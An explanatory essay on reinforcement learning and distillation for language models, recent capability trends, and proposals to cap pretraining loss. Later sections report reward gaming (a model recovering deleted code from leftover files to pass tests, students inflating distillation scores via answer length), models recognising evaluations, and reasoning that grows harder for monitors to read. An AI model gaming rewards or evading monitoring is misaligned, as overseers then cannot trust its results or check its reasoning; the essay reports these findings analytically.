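Showing the teacher the answer can make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tried this on five models that already reasoned at length. Accuracy on competition maths fell by up to 17% of its previous level, and fell further when the teacher was shown more of the solution. A teacher that has been shown the answer gives low probability to the student stopping to reconsider, so it penalises the words that begin a correction. After training, the models checked their work and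 backtracked less often.

Hübotter and colleagues had counted shorter answers as an advantage. Their models' answers were less than a third as long as those produced under group scoring, which in one chemistry example had led to 5,549 tokens of circular reasoning. Both results can hold if the lost reasoning was unnecessary for the science questions but necessary for competition maths. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. Distilling the reasoning as well as the final answer helped with tool use but hurt maths and science, where many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct solution.

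Cursor uses a more selective version in Composer 2.5, whose episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the probabilities it gives when it can see the hint. It does this only for that turn and keeps the ordinary reward for the whole episode.

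Written critiques can also speed up learning. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a small model to write instructions for a larger one that stayed fixed. Giving the small model critiques of its earlier instructions made it learn up to 2.4 times as fast but raised the final scores only modestly.

### Letting a stronger model score every token

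In on-policy distillation, the teacher is a different and usually stronger model. The student writes an attempt, the teacher reads it once, and each token gets the score

log P(token, by the teacher) − log P(token, by the student).

If the student and the teacher both give a token a probability of 0.6, its score is zero. If the student gives it 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is strongly negative, and the update makes the token less likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to a chess coach who grades every move of the student's own games. Ordinary RL is like learning only who won, and imitating a teacher's solutions is like watching a grandmaster play from positions that a beginner never reaches.

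Suppose a student model makes a 10,000-token attempt at a problem with a pass rate of 0.25. A pass-or-fail mark yields 0.81 bits on average. Suppose also that the student and teacher agree at most positions, but that at 4% of all positions the student has two equally likely continuations and can't predict which the teacher would prefer. (Zhang, Lu and colleagues had to replace about 4% of a base model's tokens to reproduce most of the gain from RL.) The teacher's feedback then yields one bit at each of those 400 positions.

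| | Pass-or-fail mark | Token-level scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per episode | 0.81 | 400 |
| Bits per token | 0.000081 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining's advantage, at 3 bits per token | 37,000 times | 75 times |

In this example, token-level scoring provides about 490 times as much information per episode. Running a teacher four times the size of the student doubles the operations per token, which reduces the advantage to about 250 times per FLOP. The added information describes what the teacher would write, so it is useful only to the extent that the teacher is right.

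Thinking Machines Lab's cost comparison starts with figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had trained a small Qwen3 model both ways from the same starting point.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

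Distillation got a better result with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on the AIME after imitating 400,000 worked solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that further imitation would have taken 9 times as much compute to reach 70% if the solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. These ratios are less certain than Qwen's because the company didn't run the longer imitation training, but extrapolated from the earlier trend to about 2 million solutions.

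The most direct comparison of RL and distillation used the same base model for both. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also works with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so in total it took 50 to 100 times less compute than RL.

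Token-level scoring also lets a model keep learning from the same task for longer. After 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, a student model came close to its teacher's AIME score. Ordinary RL on one problem would often teach the model only that problem's answer.

### Why followers gain more than leaders

The 50- to 100-fold saving leaves out the RL that produced the teacher. If that RL took 100 units of compute, distillation took one or two. A company gets the full saving only if it can use a teacher that somebody else trained. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that RL spends most of its compute searching for good strategies. A student can learn the final strategy without repeating that search.

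The method needs the teacher's probability for every token, which anyone can calculate if the teacher's parameters are published. Catching up with such a teacher therefore takes much less compute than the original RL did, but the method doesn't reduce the compute needed to surpass every existing teacher.

Leading labs can still use distillation to make small versions of their models or to combine several specialists. For V4, DeepSeek used RL to train separate models for fields such as maths and programming, then distilled more than ten of them into one. This replaced the stage in DeepSeek's previous process where a single model trained with RL on all fields together. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the combined model avoids much of the performance loss usually caused by mixing fields in RL or averaging models' parameters. The specialists still needed RL, so distillation did not improve the information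 yield of that training.

Distillation can also repair the damage from mid-training. When Thinking Machines Lab used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for the version it had trained on a mix of documents and chat, that version's instruction-following score recovered from 79% to 83%. Its score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher with the highest scores was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token scores separated the student's correct attempts from its wrong ones. A teacher that is very different from the student may give low scores to everything the student writes, right or wrong.

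Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that as the student's text gets longer, the teacher's predictions of what should come next become less certain, so its corrections get weaker and the student drifts further. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher's guidance is also unreliable on text unlike its own, and that problems arise when the two models split text into tokens differently. Their fixes for these problems improved results by 19.8% over the standard method.

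In tasks with many actions, the teacher and student may disagree strongly on a token that has no effect on the outcome. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks whether the teacher's advice at a particular decision improves what the student does afterwards, and concentrates training on the decisions where it does.

### Turning ordinary text into RL tasks

All these methods still need tasks, and good tasks take a lot of work to make. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement pre-training, which makes tasks from existing text. The program cuts off a passage, and the model reasons before predicting what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a grader.

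The team started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and used 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. Most tokens are easy to guess, so a smaller model first picked out the uncertain ones. In each of the main run's 1,000 steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 256 predictions. Compared with the original model's direct predictions, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8% on the hardest tokens and from 41.6% to 45.1% on easier ones, where it roughly matched a model more than twice the size.

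The training also helped with ordinary problems. On a set of 200 of them, the model scored 56.3% before any further RL and 58.3% after it, compared with 51.2% and 52.7% for the original model. Mid-training can cause forgetting, and this was severe when the team instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same maths text. The score fell to 10.7%, and RL raised it only to 13.0%.

Reinforcement pre-training increases the supply of tasks, but each hour of training yields less information. In ordinary pretraining, the model sees the right token after one forward pass. In reinforcement pre-training, it may write thousands of tokens over eight attempts to predict that token, and it gets at most one bit from each attempt. The extra compute is worthwhile only if practice at reasoning about text teaches the model something that predicting it directly doesn't. The results suggest that it may,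 but they come from one kind of text and a model that could already reason.

### Evidence from large models, and the risk of gaming

On-policy distillation is the best documented of these methods at large scale. DeepSeek used it to train the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, with every task sent to the relevant specialist for scoring. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists similar uses in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

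Mid-training and Cursor's targeted hints have both been used to train released models built on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor has not published a measurement of how much the hints contributed. Developers have filtered tasks by difficulty on models with more than 100 billion parameters. The evidence for self-distillation from error messages comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence for reinforcement pre-training comes from a model with 14 billion.

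Denser rewards may also be easier to game. A reward for every step or token relies on a judge to score unfinished work, which gives the model many more chances to score well without solving the task. Tests of the final result can have loopholes too, as Cursor found when its model recovered deleted code from leftover files.

Thinking Machines Lab calls its token score "unhackable" because a student can get a good score only by writing what the teacher would probably write. But *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* found that a student can improve its total score without reasoning any better, by changing the length of its answers, because token scores add up over an attempt.

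Keeping the final result in the reward is one safeguard. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers can mix token scores with a reward for the outcome, and Cursor uses its hints alongside the ordinary reward. The right mixture seems to depend on the model. Hübotter and colleagues found that combining self-distillation with group scoring worked better than self-distillation alone on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but slightly worse on one with 8 billion.

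## Whether the predicted slowdown has appeared

Ord expected AI progress to slow because two sources of progress were running out at the same time. RL had improved models with little extra compute only while labs were doing very little RL, and growth in pretraining compute had already stalled. In October 2025, Ord concluded that scaling up compute would bring less progress than many people expected. More of the progress would have to come from models reasoning for longer during use, which "lengthens timelines" for advanced AI.

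Epoch AI had made a related forecast in May 2025 that if RL compute kept rising tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would match the compute used in the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, and reasoning models might improve more slowly. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if the boost from RL ended soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward only once, by less than a year.

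Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* gave a reason to expect the opposite. It attributed the slow progress after GPT-4 mostly to slow growth in compute. GPT-4 had used about ten times as much compute as earlier models. When the essay appeared, Grok 3 was the only available frontier model trained with much more compute than GPT-4, but larger training runs were on their way.

### Progress since the forecasts

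METR's time horizons offer a fairly direct test of the predicted slowdown. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. If further RL had stopped helping and nothing had replaced it, this length should have started to double more slowly.

The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later update that found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

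In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, and would not have reached 27 hours until 13 months later. The speedup has therefore moved the trend forward by more than the "less than a year" given in the LessWrong comment. However, METR changed its tasks during this period, so the earlier and later figures aren't exactly comparable.

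The doubling time is more trustworthy than the 27-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

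Doublings of the time horizon also don't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the later doublings were probably harder to achieve than many of the earlier ones, and the steady doubling time may understate how well progress has held up.

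Scores on Epoch AI's public index of capabilities have also kept rising. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, a month after xAI announced RL "at pretraining scale". GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 the following June. Both increases equal about 15 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 a year since reasoning models appeared and 6 a year for models without reasoning. Each score is uncertain by several points, so these results rule out a severe slowdown but not a mild one.

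These measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make RL easiest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures, including the time horizon and an index consisting only of maths tests, and found no acceleration in one of them. If RL mainly improves models at the tasks they train on, as Ord suspects, progress in other areas may have been slower than these measures suggest.

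It is also early to judge Ord's forecast. If RL compute matched pretraining compute in July 2025 and has grown fivefold a year since, it would now be about ten times its July 2025 level. Ord allowed for a further jump or two from increases of that size, so strong progress up to this point is consistent with his forecast. The increases he thinks labs can't afford are still to come.

### How much of the gain came from RL?

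Steady progress could mean that RL still brings good returns, or that improvements elsewhere have made up for poor ones. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The comparison helps distinguish between these explanations because pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards.

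Anthropic's index is a version of one that Epoch AI created. It assumes that every model has a capability C and every test has a difficulty D. A model's expected score on a test is then

σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known results, so models can share a scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its numbers aren't interchangeable with the public ones: Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's.

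The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

With the same base model as GPT-4o, o1 scores 15.5 points higher, and o3 scores 6.5 points above o1. GPT-4.5, which had no comparable training in long reasoning, scores below both o1 and o3.

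The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 reflects longer reasoning as well as RL, because o1 and o3 write far more tokens before answering. OpenAI also improved its tasks and training methods between o1 and o3, so the last 6.5 points came from ten times the RL compute plus about seven months of other work. Epoch AI sees the same difficulty across the industry. RL compute, inference compute and the length of reasoning all rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

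These models also come from the period when RL used little compute and, everyone agrees, brought large gains. More recent figures for Anthropic's models cover the later period. Between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, pretraining loss barely fell, from 0.250 to 0.248, but the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points less. Training after pretraining was evidently still making a large difference in 2026. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much RL compute went into each model, so these gains could have come from more compute, better tasks or better methods.

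Different labs also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speedup was a speedup at OpenAI, whose best models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not roughly double until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale RL caused both changes, with Anthropic adopting it later.

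METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, instead attributed most of the company's recent speedup to AI helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace, but thinks some of the faster progress came from RL making progress easier. If METR is right, the speedup is little evidence about RL's returns either way, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation implies that Anthropic has recently had the same early gains OpenAI had in 2024, and that those gains may run out.

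Neither explanation fits perfectly. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's trend changed, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if the very large RL runs came months later. Anthropic's pretraining also improved over the same period, with loss falling from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell so quickly

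The other half of Ord's argument was that pretraining had stalled. That claim can be checked against OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as about 4 to 10.

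GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%, and the 0.732 loss of an unreleased model from November corresponds to 48%.

Pretraining did stall before 2026, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

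The sudden improvement may well be partly due to AI now doing much of the research. But METR estimated a twofold speedup for Anthropic, and doubling the pace of research wouldn't by itself make loss fall seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to expect the largest effects later. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made with AI's help, could come as early as 2027.

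A less dramatic possibility is that several delayed improvements arrived together. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research and used the larger supply of chips it had since acquired. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, he also described GPT-5.5 that way. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for one more big run, or several overlapping ones.

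The timing of the fall complicates this account. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5's loss was similar to GPT-4.5's, so about four fifths of the fall between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra came after GPT-5.5. If two years of saved-up research produced the fall, most of that research's effect appeared only in later and probably larger runs.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much larger. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against FLOPs instead of dates. That plot would largely settle whether OpenAI just used more compute, which would put the new models on the old line, or improved its methods or data, which would put them below it.

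Anthropic's loss also began falling faster in 2026, but the change was much smaller than OpenAI's. The two companies' losses are on different scales (Claude Fable 5.2's is 0.237) because each company measures loss on its own code, but changes in speed can still be compared. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then fell about twice as fast, at a rate of about 0.043 a year, to reach 0.225 with Anthropic's best unreleased model in November. The smaller change at Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold change owes a good deal to OpenAI's own circumstances, such as its earlier failure to scale up. Anthropic's improvement also doesn't seem to have needed enormous runs, since most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

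Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. GPT-4o's new token vocabulary might have exaggerated the bend if OpenAI did not correct for it. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, loss would have risen by about 0.045 even if the model predicted the text equally well. That would have cancelled two years of improvement at the early rate and made the curve before 2026 look flatter than it was. But the new vocabulary came in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

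### What better pretraining does to Ord's forecast

Ord's premise about pretraining seems to have been right when he wrote but wrong a few months later. His forecast of slower progress depended on that premise, because RL's weak returns would matter less if pretraining could drive progress instead. The recovery in pretraining is not evidence that RL scales well, and it makes RL's contribution in 2026 harder to estimate, since any rise in capability now has two likely causes.

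OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast, but its models' scores on general indices of capability did not rise correspondingly faster. If pretraining was contributing much more while the overall rate of progress stayed about the same, some other contribution may have shrunk. RL is an obvious candidate, and Ord predicted that its contribution would shrink.

The mismatch has other possible explanations. METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two models with the same loss could then score very differently if one gains more from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its usual reports. A given fall in loss may also produce a smaller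 gain on the index than it used to. Loss on one company's code and scores on hundreds of tests needn't improve at the same rate, and nobody has established a stable conversion between them.

Fable 5.1 scored nearly five points higher than Fable 5 with almost no change in loss, which suggests that training after pretraining was still producing gains, at least at Anthropic. To test Ord's claim properly, a lab would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL compute and publish the scores. None of the leading labs has done this for its recent models.

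Progress could also slow for a reason outside Ord's argument. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If labs hold back deliberately, slower progress in 2027 would be weak evidence that RL had become too expensive.

### Should labs limit pretraining loss?

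Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal for a coordinated slowdown. As Kaplan summarises it, labs would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. How well this would work depends a good deal on how far RL can make up for weaker pretraining.

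Loss has practical advantages as a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number and keeps falling long after models have solved most of a given test. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before they start RL, which Pachocki regards as a potentially risky stage. Outside OpenAI, Cotra called loss a natural measure to set limits around, and another METR researcher considered it much better than compute, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

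Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use a compute threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which models count as frontier models. Most of Anthropic's models in 2026 fall below it, and the company has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

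A limit on loss would catch gains from more efficient pretraining but miss gains from RL. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. It is also hard to know where to set the limit. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

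Kaplan also worries that labs could make their losses look worse with almost no downside. A developer might change how it reduces the size of updates at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished model less capable, and nobody would complain because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To look weaker on an index of capabilities, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could detect a lie more easily.

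The objection most relevant to RL is that a cap on pretraining would push labs to do more RL. Kaplan expects labs would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them with very intense RL, perhaps even moving some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

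As evidence, Kaplan published results from automated tests of four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the base models got stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls these results preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The models also differ in the strength of their pretraining, whereas Kaplan's warning is about the amount of RL. The results suggest that a stronger base model is easier to align, but they can't show that additional RL makes a model more dangerous.

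OpenAI's main worry, by contrast, is that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model with better pretraining can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI has found that its models can complete a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects monitoring models to benefit from better pretraining too. He still considers it riskier to cap pretraining alone and leave RL unrestricted.

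Kaplan's clearest examples of RL overtaking better pretraining, o1 and o3, come from a time when more RL added little to the cost of training, which is no longer true. If returns are as low as Ord believes, a lab facing a cap on pretraining could make up only part of the loss by buying more RL compute. It could still look for better RL methods, and Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that labs would use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. In that case, a cap would slow progress only until they found them.

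Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with measurements of finished models. The measurements would cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up the lab's own research, and how much people are still involved in that research. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would test models before release, since labs may use the strongest ones internally for months. He also supports Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period, in which a lab would wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities.
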